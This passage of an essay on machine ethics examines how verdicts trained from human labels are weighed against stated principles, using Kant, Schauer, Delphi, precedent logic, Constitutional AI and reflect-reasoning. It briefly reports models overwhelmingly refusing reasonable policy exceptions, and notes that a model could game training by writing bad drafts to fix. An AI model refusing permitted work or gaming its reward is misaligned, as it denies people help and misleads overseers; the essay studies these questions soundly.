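The equation has two solutions, p = 0.8 and p = 0.2. If p = 0.8, both labellers are right about 64 acts and both wrong about 4, which makes 68. If p = 0.2, they are both right about 4 and both wrong about 64, which gives the same total. Agreement between the labellers therefore narrows the accuracy of the labels to two values, which we couldn't do by comparing a model with the labels it learned to copy. To choose between them, we have to assume that people's moral judgments are right more often than not.

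We also have to assume that the mistakes are independent, which is harder to believe. Two people from the town that pays women less will agree about pay because they share a prejudice, and the equation will make them look more reliable than they are. Choosing labellers with different backgrounds reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

For someone who already has reason to trust the people checking a model, partly independent checks can justify believing that the model is reliable. This is also the only one of these responses that can persuade some doubters. A doctor who trusts an experienced ethics committee but not a model could give both the same new cases, without letting either see the other's answers. If they usually agreed, the doctor would have a good reason to trust the model more, and if they didn't, a good reason not to use it. Someone who also doubts the committee's judgment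 would learn only how often the two agree.

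## When a verdict conflicts with a stated principle, which should give way?

A model trained on people's verdicts will sometimes classify an act as permissible when its developers' own principles forbid it. For example, if the model classifies the householder's lie to the murderer as permissible and the developers believe that deceiving is always wrong, they can't accept both the verdict and the principle. Which one they should give up depends partly on how the conflict arose. Comparing the model with an ethics committee might change how far they trust its verdicts in general, but it wouldn't settle this case.

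### Five sources of conflict

The simplest cause of a conflict is a mistaken label. Someone who judges hundreds of cases in an afternoon may accidentally mark the seller's lie about the failing brakes "permissible". Asking the same person again will usually reveal the mistake, and the principle can stay as it was.

Asking again doesn't help if all the judges share a bias. Bennett's *The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn* (1974) discusses the episode in Mark Twain's novel where Huck helps his friend Jim escape from slavery. People in Huck's part of Missouri treat owning a slave like owning anything else, and Huck has never questioned this. When two men hunting for runaways ask about the man on his raft, he can't bring himself to give Jim up, but afterwards he is sure he has done wrong. A developer collecting labels there would have found wide agreement, including from Huck, that helping Jim was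 wrong. All those verdicts conflict with the principle that nobody can own another person, and the verdicts are mistaken.

In the murderer case, most people think the principle leaves out an exception. Kant was replying to Benjamin Constant, who had argued that we owe the truth only to people who have a right to it, and that nobody has a right to a truth that injures others. In *On a Supposed Right to Tell Lies from Benevolent Motives* (1797), Kant answered that principles can be made more specific for particular circumstances but can't have exceptions, because exceptions destroy the universality that makes them principles. He also argued that any lie wrongs humanity in general by weakening trust in what people say, and so in contracts. It is hard to see how lying to a murderer would make anyone trust contracts less, and *Bidding Farewell to Kant's Murderer at the Door* (Cambridge University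 Press, 2025) calls Kant's argument about trust "woefully inadequate philosophically" and traces it to a pamphlet that Michaelis published in 1750.

Kant also pointed out that the lie might backfire. If the victim has slipped out unnoticed and the householder says the victim isn't home, the murderer may leave and meet the victim in the street. This is a fair warning against overconfidence, but telling the truth is at least as likely to end in a death. Some of Kant's followers instead try to show that his theory permits the lie. *Lying, Deception and Kant* describes Christine Korsgaard's argument that the lie passes Kant's test of whether an act would still work if everyone in the same position did it. The paper explains that a murderer who hides her intentions assumes the householder doesn't know about them, so she wouldn't expect a lie even if everyone lied to murderers.

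Sometimes a principle is simply false, and adding exceptions can't fix it. Bennett's example is Horace's line that it is sweet and fitting to die for one's country. The poet Wilfred Owen went enthusiastically to fight in the First World War. He later described watching a man choke to death in a gas attack, and called Horace's line "the old Lie".

Finally, a verdict may seem to conflict with a sound principle because someone has misapplied the principle. An actor who announces on stage that he is the King of Denmark deceives nobody, so a model that permits the performance doesn't conflict with a rule against deceiving. Models also make this kind of mistake when they apply written rules. *SafePyramid* (2026), a test of whether models can check conversations against a policy they have just received, found that they often match keywords without checking what the rule covers or who is speaking.

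People who agree on all the facts may still disagree about which kind of conflict they are facing. Constant thought the principle about lying needed an exception. Kant could have said that Constant's readers shared a bias in favour of kind lies, and a utilitarian might say that the principle was false from the start. We have to make some of the disputed moral judgments in order to diagnose the conflict.

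### Four policies

Developers can instead decide in advance how to handle conflicts, for example by letting the verdict override the principle. The best argument for this policy is that a person looking at a particular case can notice things nobody thought of when stating the principle. Schauer (1991), in *Rules and the Rule of Law*, describes rules as generalisations that usually cover too much or too little. A restaurant's "No dogs allowed" sign admits bears and pigs if read literally, and excludes a well-behaved guide dog that anyone at the door can see should be let in.

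This policy fails badly in Huck's Missouri, where it would make a shared prejudice permanent. It can also mislead unprejudiced people. Sherwin (2006) explains in *Judges as Rulemakers* that judges who make a rule while deciding a case tend to see its facts as more typical than they are, and want a result that seems fair to the people in front of them. A rule that suits that case may work less well in later ones. Similarly, a developer who has just read about the householder might add an exception for lying to dangerous people, and later find that the model permits lies to anyone who sounds angry.

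Another policy is to keep the principle and give up the verdict. Bennett thinks we need principles for the times when our sympathies fail us, such as when we are angry, depressed or feeling mean. Even kind feelings can mislead. A mother whose sick child screams at the sight of the doctor may want to hold on to the child, but she should probably let the doctor examine him. A principle can also correct widely shared verdicts, as the principle against owning people would have done in slaveholding Missouri.

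However, the principle itself may be terrible. Bennett argues that Heinrich Himmler, who ran the Nazi concentration camps, had a morality, meaning principles he sincerely accepted. Himmler felt some ordinary human sympathy, but he saw overcoming it as a painful duty and went on murdering millions of people. Following a principle too rigidly also causes much smaller errors. *Teaching AI to Handle Exceptions* (2025) compared language models with 303 people on whether to make exceptions to a stated policy. The models overwhelmingly refused. People were more flexible, especially about trivial violations such as going one cent over a price limit.

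A developer could also revise whichever side has less support, as people do when they seek reflective equilibrium. *Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment* (Brophy, 2025) recommends this for language models. In an example Brophy takes from Rawls, the principle that whatever the majority wants is just may seem plausible, but it has to give way to our firm judgment that individuals have a right to freedom of conscience. Bennett similarly tests his principles against his sympathies but refuses to give sympathy a "blank cheque". He thinks, for instance, that the ghastly things that happened in the Second World War should not have turned someone fighting on the Allied side into a pacifist.

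This policy has the advantage of not assuming whether the verdict or the principle is wrong, but people may adjust the one that could have corrected them. Bennett describes the eighteenth-century theologian Jonathan Edwards, who argued that sinners deserve eternal torment. Pity for the damned might have given Edwards a reason to doubt this. Instead, he made his view of the proper feelings fit his principles by concluding that the saints in heaven will feel no pity, because they will know that it isn't fitting.

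The remaining policy is to report the conflict without resolving it. A model might answer that most people would permit the householder's lie, that this conflicts with a general rule against deceiving, and that it can't tell which is mistaken. This keeps information that the other policies discard, and lets people with different moral views decide for themselves. But it doesn't help a householder who has a murderer at the door and must say something. It can also make a question look more open than it is. For example, telling Huck that opinions differ on whether Jim should be free would have been accurate but wouldn't have helped him much.

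### Weighing a verdict against a principle

To revise whichever side has less support, we need some way to compare them, and probability theory offers one. Suppose we know only that an act deceives someone, and on that basis we think the probability that it is permissible is 0.2. The principle that deceiving is wrong therefore counts as strong evidence against the act but allows for exceptions. A judge then studies the details and calls the act permissible. If she is right 90% of the time, both about permissible acts and about wrong ones, Bayes' theorem gives

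P(permissible | she calls it permissible) = (0.2 × 0.9) ÷ (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.18 ÷ 0.26 ≈ 0.69.

If 200 of 1,000 deceptive acts are permissible and 800 are wrong, the judge correctly permits 180 of the 200 and mistakenly permits 80 of the 800. She therefore permits 260 acts against the principle and is right about 180 of them, or 69%. This is lower than her usual 90% because four times as many of the deceptive acts are wrong as are permissible.

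Now suppose a second judge is just as accurate as the first, and the two make their mistakes independently. Of the 260 acts the first judge permits, the second also permits 162 of the 180 permissible ones and 8 of the 80 wrong ones. When both judges call an act permissible, they are therefore right with probability 162 ÷ 170, or about 0.95. If the second judge merely repeated the first, it would permit all 260, and we would learn nothing from their agreement.

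| Evidence about a deceptive act | Probability that it is permissible |
|---|---|
| The principle alone | 0.20 |
| One judge, right 70% of the time, permits it | 0.37 |
| One judge, right 90% of the time, permits it | 0.69 |
| A second 90% judge agrees, but always repeats the first | 0.69 |
| A second 90% judge agrees, but repeats the first half the time | 0.80 |
| A second, independent 90% judge agrees | 0.95 |

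With these numbers, a single verdict outweighs the principle only if the judge is right more than 80% of the time. If someone gives the act no chance of being permissible, as Kant would, the principle wins however many judges disagree, because zero multiplied by anything is zero. Someone who thinks a judge can't be wrong will abandon any principle that gives the act even a slight chance of being permissible.

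### Where the numbers come from

The calculation is only as reliable as its two inputs, and both depend on moral judgments. Someone has to judge a sample of deceptive acts to estimate that one in five is permissible, and someone has to compare a judge's verdicts with the correct ones to find that she is right 90% of the time. The calculation therefore still faces the problem of the criterion.

Testing the judge on undisputed cases may overestimate her accuracy, because verdicts and principles tend to conflict in less familiar cases. Developers can also easily count the same evidence twice. If they derived the figure of 0.2 from her earlier verdicts, any prejudice in those verdicts affects both inputs.

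Two people can do the calculation correctly and still disagree because they started with different probabilities. Someone who starts with a probability of 0.02 instead of 0.2 will end at about 0.16 after hearing from the same judge, and will still think the act is probably wrong. The calculation doesn't settle which starting probability is right, but it lets them see that they disagree about how often deception is permissible, not about the judge, so they can discuss that more specific question.

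### What to believe and what to do

A model should not necessarily do or recommend an act just because it concludes that the act is probably permissible. Of the 260 deceptive acts that the first judge permitted, 80 were wrong and 180 were permissible. If doing a wrong act is three times as bad as passing up a permissible one, then doing all 260 is as bad as passing up 240 permissible acts (80 × 3), while refusing them all means passing up only 180. Refusing is therefore better, even though each act is more likely than not to be permissible.

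Consulting the second, independent judge could be better still. If the model goes ahead only when both approve, it does 8 wrong acts and passes up 18 permissible ones, which reduces the total loss to 8 × 3 + 18 = 42. Asking is worthwhile as long as the burden of asking is smaller than this reduction. That will often be true for a hospital deciding what its doctors may tell patients, but the householder has no time to ask.

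Consequentialists, who judge acts by how good their results are, similarly separate belief from action, since almost none of them advise people to calculate the results each time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule Consequentialism* (2003) gives four reasons for this. People often don't know what the results will be, and finding out may take more effort than the decision is worth. They also make mistakes, especially when in a hurry or when they have something to gain. Finally, if everyone knew that others would lie or break promises whenever it seemed best, they might stop trusting one another. D. H. Hodgson argued in 1967 that trust would break down in this way, but Peter Singer and David Lewis argued in 1972 that it would not.

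A related reason for keeping to a stated rule is that people can predict the verdicts and plan around them. Schauer thinks lawyers often overstate this advantage. Predictability may matter more for language models, since changing the point of view in a story can reverse their verdicts. But a rule makes a model predictable only if the model applies it consistently, and the keyword errors in *SafePyramid* show that models don't always do this.

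Another question is who has the authority to revise a principle. Schauer imagines a police officer who wants to tap a suspect's phone without the court order the law requires. The officer may be right that the tap would prevent serious crimes and do no harm. Many people, including Schauer, would still be reluctant to let the officer add an exception to the law. Similarly, if Congress decided that senators should be at least thirty-five instead of thirty, it couldn't simply apply the new limit, even if the change would improve the Constitution.

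A model that finds a good exception to a hospital's rule is in much the same position as the officer. It can point out the problem to the people who can change the rule, and follow the rule in the meantime. The argument for doing this is strong when those people are accountable and willing to listen, but much weaker when they are like the slaveholders of Missouri, who had the authority to change the law and would have ignored any objection to it.

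### Following a rule that seems wrong in this case

Schauer also defends rules on grounds other than authority. He distinguishes people who treat a rule as a rule of thumb, and drop it whenever it seems to give the wrong result, from people who treat the rule itself as a reason to act, even then. The second group will make some bad decisions. But people who are free to depart from rules also make bad decisions, because they misjudge when to depart. Schauer asks whether it could be immoral to prefer a procedure that makes six mistakes in a thousand to one that makes ten. Someone who objects to the six mistakes needs to show that they could avoid them without making others.

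Whether this argument succeeds depends on the error rates. Among the 1,000 deceptive acts, a person who always followed the principle would make 200 mistakes by refusing every permissible act. Someone who always followed the 90% judge would make 100 mistakes, and someone who always followed a 70% judge would make 300. If all mistakes are equally bad, the rule is better than the weaker judge and worse than the stronger one. If doing a wrong act is three times as bad as refusing a permissible one, the rule is better than both, because the stronger judge's mistakes then count as 80 × 3 + 20 = 260, compared with 200 for the rule. Schauer accepts that the answer will vary and says explicitly that he isn't claiming rules are always good.

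One objection is that averages are a poor reason to make a mistake we can see. The restaurant owner can tell without statistics that the guide dog should be let in. Schauer replies that people probably underestimate how often they are wrong, so they may reasonably decide in advance not to trust their judgment about exceptions. That is convincing for the police officer, who badly wants to catch the suspect, but less so for the restaurant owner, who has nothing to gain from admitting the dog.

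Schauer also argues that a designer and a decision-maker can reasonably want different things. Suppose the officer ought to do whatever seems best after considering everything, including the value of having rules. The people who design the police force may still expect officers to make too many mistakes this way, and so have good reason to stop them from deciding like this. Schauer calls this the "asymmetry of authority". By the same reasoning, developers could, without being confused or hypocritical, build a model that keeps to a rule even when departing from it would be right. They would still share responsibility for any harm the rule does.

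A less rigid option is to give rules what Schauer calls presumptive force. The decision-maker follows the rule unless there is a reason "of great strength" not to, and tolerates results that are only slightly wrong. Critics object that nobody can know whether such a reason exists without examining the whole case, which the rule was supposed to make unnecessary. Schauer tentatively answers that a quick look is enough, since a reason strong enough to override the rule will usually be conspicuous. A developer could treat uncertain verdicts similarly by requiring a probability of at least 0.9 before a model departs from a rule. In the earlier example, it would take the approval of two independent judges to reach that threshold.

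Rule-consequentialism, which Brad Hooker defends, gives rules a deeper role. On this view, an act is wrong if it breaks the rules that would be best for nearly everyone to accept. Critics have argued that the theory is self-defeating. Whenever stealing would do more good than not stealing, a better rule would seem to be "don't steal, except in cases like this". With enough exceptions, the rules would require exactly the acts with the best results, so we wouldn't need the rules.

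The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers that rules with too many exceptions cause problems of their own. People tempted to steal would persuade themselves that an exception applied, others would worry about their property, and children would struggle to learn the rules. Learning the rules is less of a problem for a machine, which can store thousands of exceptions, but it could still misuse them. *SafePyramid* found that models often invoke an exception because one phrase seems to fit it, and miss other details that rule it out. *ContextAdapt* (2026) tested models on documented exceptions to professional rules and found the opposite mistake more common. The models overlooked an exception that applied in 3.5% of the relevant responses, and used one that didn't apply in 1.3%.

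Critics also accuse rule-consequentialists of "rule worship", or following rules even when the result will be disastrous. Hooker responds by including a rule that we must prevent disasters, even if this means breaking other rules. This rule applies only when much is at stake, so it doesn't permit every lie that does slightly more good than harm. But we still have to decide what counts as a disaster, and the threshold may be lower for telling a lie than for injuring an innocent person. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Woollard argues in *Hooker's rule-consequentialism, disasters, demandingness, and arbitrary distinctions* that this vagueness doesn't weaken the theory.

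A vague exception is harder to build into a model than to defend in a theory. Preventing a friend's murder presumably justifies the householder's lie. The doctor who hides a test result from a heart patient also hopes to prevent a death, but the danger is less certain, and the patient has a claim to the truth that the murderer lacks. Developers who give a model a rule against lying, with an exception for disasters, still have to decide whether the exception covers the doctor. They will probably decide by asking whether the doctor's lie seems wrong.

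## How do working systems combine cases and principles?

Developers need a procedure for deciding whether an exception for lies that prevent disasters covers the doctor, because thousands of similar questions will follow. Some use a principle to choose extra training cases, some check a model's verdicts against rules afterwards, and others write the principles first and train the model to follow them. The choice of procedure largely determines whether a verdict or a principle takes precedence when the two conflict.

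### Extra cases and extra rules for Delphi

Delphi wrongly denied people's rights in 1.3% of test statements. To reduce these errors, Jiang and colleagues selected 78,131 questions that people had typed into Delphi's public demo, most of them about gender, race or other social identities. They showed each question and Delphi's answer to at least three people, who corrected the answer if they thought it was wrong. They then trained Delphi+ on both these labels and Delphi's original ones, and it had an error rate of 0.7%.

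For Delphi+, the researchers chose their questions partly on the principle that everyone has the same rights, but people supplied the answers. If most of those people had denied that homeless people have a particular right, Delphi+ would have learned to deny it too. So people's verdicts override the principle when the two conflict. This works when people's considered answers are better than the ones a model picked up by accident.

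DelphiHybrid, from the same project, gives rules a vote of their own. It judges an act in four steps:

1. GPT-3 rewrites the description in several ways, and another program splits it into parts.
2. Delphi judges the original description, each rewritten version and each part.
3. A model of everyday knowledge predicts the act's likely causes and effects, and hand-written rules turn these predictions into further judgments.
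4. A program finds judgments that contradict each other, decides which to drop, and takes a majority vote among the rest.

The hand-written rules are based on ten principles from the philosopher Bernard Gert, including ones against killing, causing pain and deceiving. Gert wanted to describe the moral system that most thoughtful people already use. Jiang and colleagues don't endorse his theory and note that other developers could use different rules.

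The program decides which judgments to drop by solving a maximum satisfiability problem (MAX-SAT). It scores every possible selection by adding up the weights of the judgments the selection keeps, plus one point for each contradiction it removes. Delphi's judgments of the whole act, in the original or a rewritten form, each have a weight of 3. Its judgments of the parts and the judgments from rules each have a weight of 1.

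Suppose the program has three judgments about lying to a murderer to save a friend. Delphi labels the whole act acceptable (weight 3) and the part "saving a friend" acceptable (weight 1), but the act is wrong under the rule against deceiving (weight 1). The third judgment contradicts the other two.

| Selection | Weight kept | Contradictions removed | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep all three | 5 | 0 | 5 |
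| Drop the rule's judgment | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Drop Delphi's judgment of the whole act | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Drop Delphi's judgment of "saving a friend" | 4 | 1 | 5 |

The other four selections, which drop two or more judgments, score at most 5. The program therefore drops the rule's judgment and keeps the other two, which are in favor of the lie.

These weights favour Delphi's verdict on the whole act even when it is badly wrong. If Delphi judged genocide acceptable when it creates jobs, dropping that verdict would lose 3 points and gain 1 for each contradiction removed. Dropping it would be the best choice only if at least four weight-1 judgments contradicted it, though a verdict kept at this step could still lose the final vote. Rules can gain influence because the researchers implemented each principle in several versions, and each version adds a judgment.

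DelphiHybrid's accuracy was 3.7 points higher than Delphi's on difficult, morally charged questions from the demo, and 2.0 points lower on ordinary test examples. Rules seem to help most where the training cases are a poor guide. But the researchers measured accuracy by agreement with human labels, and they chose the weights by testing them on a separate set of cases, so the influence of the rules depended on the labels too. A clearer advantage is that developers can see which judgments the program dropped, and change a rule or a weight if they disagree.

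### Letting decided cases bind later ones

Gert's principles came from outside the training cases. In common-law countries such as England and the United States, courts also draw principles from the cases themselves, because a decision in one case limits what later courts may decide. The philosopher John Horty developed a formal model of this practice. Canavotto's *Precedential Constraint Derived from Inconsistent Case Bases* describes a decided case as having three parts: a set of factors that each favour one side, an outcome, and a reason for the outcome, which consists of one or more factors favouring the winning side. The decision ranks this reason above all the losing side's factors in that case. A later decision must not reverse any of these rankings.

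Suppose a judge permits the householder's lie to the murderer. Two factors favour the lie: it prevents serious harm, and the listener intends to hurt someone. One factor, deception, counts against it. The judge gives preventing serious harm as the reason, so the decision ranks preventing serious harm above avoiding deception.

A second judge then considers a lifeguard who falsely shouts that there is a shark, to get swimmers out of a dangerous current. This lie also deceives people and prevents serious harm. Condemning it because it deceives would rank deceiving above preventing serious harm, which would contradict the first decision, so the second judge must follow the precedent and permit the lie. The swimmers, unlike the murderer, mean no harm, but this difference doesn't change the result because the first judge's reason did not mention the listener's intentions. If it had, the second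 judge could have decided either way.

The doctor who hides a test result from a heart patient also deceives someone to prevent serious harm, but the patient is entitled to the truth, a factor against the lie that was absent from the householder's case. The judge can distinguish the cases and condemn the doctor's lie for that reason. This ranks the patient's entitlement above preventing serious harm, a comparison the earlier decision had not made. The judge could also permit the doctor's lie, but could not condemn it merely because it deceives.

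By condemning the doctor, the judge in effect adds an exception to a rule, so lies that prevent serious harm are now permissible unless the listener is entitled to the truth. The legal theorists A. W. B. Simpson and Joseph Raz understood precedent this way, holding that later courts may narrow an earlier rule as long as it still gives the same results in the cases that relied on it. *Constraint and Freedom in the Common Law* shows that two such models of precedent are equivalent, and recommends thinking of courts as gradually building a shared ranking of reasons instead of making and modifying rules.

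An earlier verdict therefore decides a later case unless the two cases differ in a relevant way. This makes verdicts more consistent, but it also preserves mistakes. If the first judge in Huck Finn's Missouri had ruled that a runaway must be returned because the law made him someone's property, later judges would have had to return others in the same position. Real courts can sometimes overrule a bad precedent, but only after recognising that it is bad.

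Collections of human verdicts also contain contradictions. If a new decision had to leave the whole collection consistent, a single existing contradiction would rule out every possible decision. Canavotto instead requires only that a new decision add no new contradictions, and proves that at least one decision is then always allowed. She also shows that this is practical to check. With ten factors on each side, there are more than a million pairs of opposing reasons to compare, but her method needs at most 150 comparisons when there are 50 earlier decisions for each side, however many factors there are.

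How generally the judge describes the reason for a decision also affects which later cases the decision covers. In *The Importance of Intermediate Factors*, Canavotto and Horty give the example of two parents, Jo and Jack. Their daughter Emma folded her clothes but was inattentive in class. Jo lets her have ice cream, reasoning that Emma behaved well at home and that this matters more than misbehaving at school. Their son Max, who made his bed but interrupted his teacher, then asks Jack for ice cream. Jack must say yes, because Max also behaved well at home and badly at school. If Jo had compared only folded clothes with inattention, the decision would not have covered Max's case, and Jack could have refused.

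Trevor Bench-Capon, who works on AI and law, objects that general descriptions of this kind often come from researchers organising the law's factors, not from the law itself. Canavotto and Horty accept that he may be right about the legal systems he studied, but they want a theory that also covers moral and other practical reasoning. Their example is a good reason to record people's reasons as well as their verdicts, because a model can't learn from the label "permissible" alone whether Emma got her ice cream for folding her clothes or for behaving well at home.

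Canavotto, Horty and Eric Pacuit have discussed using such a model in a robot childminder, according to *Normative Reasoning for AI* by Ciabattoni, Horty and colleagues. Parents could teach the robot by deciding cases as they came up, without first writing a complete set of rules. But someone would still have to tell it which facts are factors and which side each one favours.

*Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE* (2026) describes a related design. It combines a general theory of which facts are reasons with observations of the current situation, and uses Horty's logic to work out which kinds of action are justified. The design relies on the assumption that reasons usually stay the same across contexts, so that harm counts against an act in therapy as well as in transport. This is plausible for harm, but Dancy, a holist about reasons, denies that it holds for reasons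 in general.

### Learning how much reasons weigh

A ranking shows which reason outweighs another, but not by how much. In *Estimating Weights of Reasons Using Metaheuristics*, Alcaraz, Knoks and Streit give each reason a numerical weight and learn the weights from cases with known verdicts. They use a genetic algorithm, which tries many sets of weights, keeps those that best reproduce the verdicts, varies them, and repeats the process.

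For example, suppose preventing serious harm counts 3 in favour of an act, deceiving counts 2 against it, and being paid counts 2 against it. The householder's lie has 3 in favour and 2 against, so the model approves of it. The servant lied to the poisoner but accepted a reward, so that lie has 3 in favour and 4 against, and the model condemns it. Weights of 5, 1 and 10 would give the same two verdicts. But suppose a surveyor, for a fee, truthfully warns that a roof is about to fall. With the first set of weights the model approves of the warning by 3 to 2, while with the second set it condemns the warning by 10 to 5. More cases would help rule out the second set, and people can easily see from the weights that 10 is far too high for being paid.

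In the simplest version of this model, an act is required if the reasons in its favour weigh more, forbidden if those against it weigh more, and optional only if they balance exactly. The householder would then be required to lie, and very few acts would be optional. The researchers also let some facts strengthen, weaken or cancel a reason. This makes the model more realistic but adds numbers to estimate from the same cases.

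Their approach resembles an older system called GenEth, by Michael and Susan Leigh Anderson. Experts first list the morally relevant features of a subject such as medical care, then judge which of two acts is right in particular dilemmas. From these judgments, the program derives a principle about the relative importance of the features and uses it to choose between acts in new cases. In 2024, Arduin Findeis and colleagues proposed a similar method for language models, called Inverse Constitutional AI. A model generates principles that might explain people's choices between pairs of answers, and keeps the ones that best predict those choices.

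These methods initially give verdicts priority over principles, keeping a principle only if it fits the verdicts. But once a principle is put into words, people can object to it. If developers extracted a principle of preferring the longer answer, they would probably decide that their labellers had made a mistake. The same preference could go unnoticed in a network trained directly on the labels.

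### Training a model to follow written principles

Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, starts from principles instead. Its developers write a "constitution" in ordinary language and use it in two phases of training. In the first phase, a model answers a request, criticises its answer against a principle, and revises it. The developers then train the model on the revised answers. In the second phase, the model writes pairs of answers, an AI judge picks the one that better follows the constitution, and further training rewards answers like those the judge picked.

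For example, suppose someone asks for help writing an advertisement that describes a car with failing brakes as safe. The model's first draft might do this. A critique based on a principle against helping with wrongdoing would point out the danger to the buyer, and the revised answer might offer to write an honest advertisement instead. The model revises the draft to fit the principle, which stays fixed whatever the draft contains.

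Human examples still have a large influence. A principle such as "promote human flourishing" has almost no effect until the model interprets it, which it learned to do from text that people wrote. An AI judge that misinterprets a principle can also reward answers that make the same mistake, for much the same reason that a model can't confirm its reliability by grading itself.

Models trained in this way learn one fixed set of principles. Bell, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning*, instead train a model to apply principles it hasn't seen before. The model drafts an answer, considers how well it follows the principles in the prompt, decides whether to keep or revise it, and writes a final version. It first learns this format from examples written mostly by a larger model. In a second stage, an AI judge compares answers and rewards revisions that improve on the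 draft. The judge also compares the drafts with the original model's answers, because the model could otherwise earn rewards by writing bad drafts and fixing them. During training, each request comes with a random selection from a pool of 125 principles, so the model can't succeed by memorising one set.

Bell and colleagues trained five models and tested them on principles they had kept out of training. An AI judge decided which of two answers followed the principles better.

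| Alternative to reflect-reasoning | How often the judge preferred reflect-reasoning |
|---|---|
| The original model, with the principles in its prompt | 82.5% to 94.7% |
| The original model, also prompted to criticise and revise its answer | 66.8% to 86.9% |
| One model trained by Constitutional AI, with the new principles in its prompt | 77.1% |

The advantage over Constitutional AI was smaller on financial questions (59.0%) than on medical ones (72.4%). This test suits reflect-reasoning because it measures how well models adapt to new principles, a skill Constitutional AI was not designed to teach.

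Some of the gains also come from revising more often. The new models revised more than 90% of their answers, while the original models, when prompted to reconsider, revised between 21% and 99%. For the larger of two Olmo models, the judge preferred reflect-reasoning 84.5% of the time overall, but only 58.6% of the time when both versions had revised, a figure too uncertain to rule out an even split. For another model, Tulu, the preference fell only from 86.9% to 82.9% in the same comparison, which is better evidence that training improved the revisions themselves.

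The researchers checked the AI judge against 162 people. The judge preferred the reflect-reasoning answer in 91.3% of comparisons, while a majority of the people preferred it in 85.3%, so the judge may have been somewhat too favourable. Like the judge, the people were judging how well each answer followed the given principles, so neither figure measures whether the principles were good or whether following them was right in a particular case.

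The models in these tests did not always follow the written principles. When Bell and colleagues supplied a deliberately harmful constitution, the models complied with harmful requests in less than half a percent of cases, whether or not they had the new training. What the models had learned earlier overrode the principles in the prompt. This is reassuring when the principles are harmful, but it also means a constitution has less authority than it seems to. Bell and colleagues acknowledge that their method also has no explicit way to give one principle priority over another. If a prompt tells the model both to be honest and to protect life, the model has to decide for itself what to do about the doctor.

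### Using cases to interpret principles

Judges have long faced the problem of applying general language to unexpected cases. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026) compares how judges extend patterns in past decisions to new cases with how language models extend patterns in their training data. When several extensions fit equally well, judges choose among them by considering justice, policy or principle.

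Caputo connects Constitutional AI with Ronald Dworkin, who thought judges should look for the principles that best fit and justify past decisions. He connects training on cases with Cass Sunstein, who emphasises reasoning by analogy. Sunstein points out that people can often agree on how to decide a case without agreeing on a theory that explains why. For example, Kant's critics could all permit the householder's lie even if some cared about the consequences and others about what the murderer was entitled to know.

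The comparison with Sunstein is closer than the one with Dworkin. Dworkin's judge has to find principles that fit earlier decisions, while Constitutional AI takes its principles as given and never tests them against a body of verdicts. Judges also publish their reasons, which later courts can examine and distinguish, but most training labels come without reasons. Caputo more usefully suggests that developers should pay closer attention to how rules and cases work together.

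Two of the projects Caputo discusses try to combine cases and principles. In 2023, K. J. Kevin Feng and colleagues proposed building "case repositories" for particular subjects. They begin with questions that people might ask an AI system and have experts identify the features that matter. A language model then varies those features to create new cases, and members of the public judge them. Varying one feature at a time is a good way to find where verdicts change. People might, for instance, accept a lie told to a violent stranger but condemn the same lie told to a worried relative.

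In Quan Ze Chen and Amy Zhang's "case law grounding," a person or model judging a new case sees similar past cases and how the group decided them. Chen and Zhang found that this helped both people and language models match a group's decisions better than written guidelines alone did. Like held-out agreement, this result doesn't show that the group was right.

Precedents are especially helpful when a principle is vague. A rule against "deceiving users without good reason" leaves open what counts as a good reason, and ten decided cases would explain this better than a longer definition. But someone has to decide which earlier cases are similar. The model may permit the doctor's lie if the search program matches it with the householder's, because both lies prevent a death, but may condemn it if the program matches it with a bank hiding a customer's losses.

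### Revising principles as well as verdicts

Brophy argues that language-model training already resembles reflective equilibrium in some ways. The raw text a model first learns from corresponds to unexamined moral opinions, and the human feedback that developers collect later corresponds to considered judgments. Testers who try to provoke bad behaviour look for counterexamples, as philosophers do when testing a moral theory. The repeated rounds of criticism and training correspond to adjusting verdicts and principles to fit each other.

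Brophy thinks the resemblance breaks down because the constitution usually stays fixed during training. If an answer conflicts with a principle, training changes the model to give a different answer and leaves the principle unchanged, even if the original answer was better. Brophy compares this with the US Supreme Court, which can reinterpret the Constitution without amending it.

The comparison is less exact about the constitution, which Brophy sometimes counts among the moral principles under examination and sometimes among the background theories used to examine them. This matters because background theories are supposed to have independent support, which a document doesn't gain just because a company wrote it. Brophy also concedes that a model doesn't reflect on its beliefs as a person does, so its designers have to do the real reflecting.

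Brophy suggests bringing training closer to reflective equilibrium by having models periodically reconsider earlier verdicts in light of new cases, or by having models with different moral outlooks debate each other. These are sensible experiments, but they don't settle who may change the constitution when a debate reveals a problem. A model that could rewrite its own principles whenever they conflicted with its verdicts would lose the protection that principles are meant to provide.

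Anthropic and OpenAI both let fixed rules settle some conflicts and leave others to judgment. Anthropic's 2023 constitution was a list of principles, some based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. The version published in January 2026 relies more on explaining its reasons and on the model's judgment, but keeps a few prohibitions that no argument is supposed to override. OpenAI's Model Spec, first published in 2024, ranks instructions so that higher-level ones override lower-level ones, and shows how to apply them with example conversations.

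Reflect-reasoning could make such revisions quicker, because developers can change the principles in a prompt without retraining the model. If the doctor's case led them to narrow an exception for lies that prevent serious harm, they could immediately test the new wording on the cases of the householder, the servant and the lifeguard. Wherever a verdict changed, they would have to decide whether the change was a correction or a mistake.
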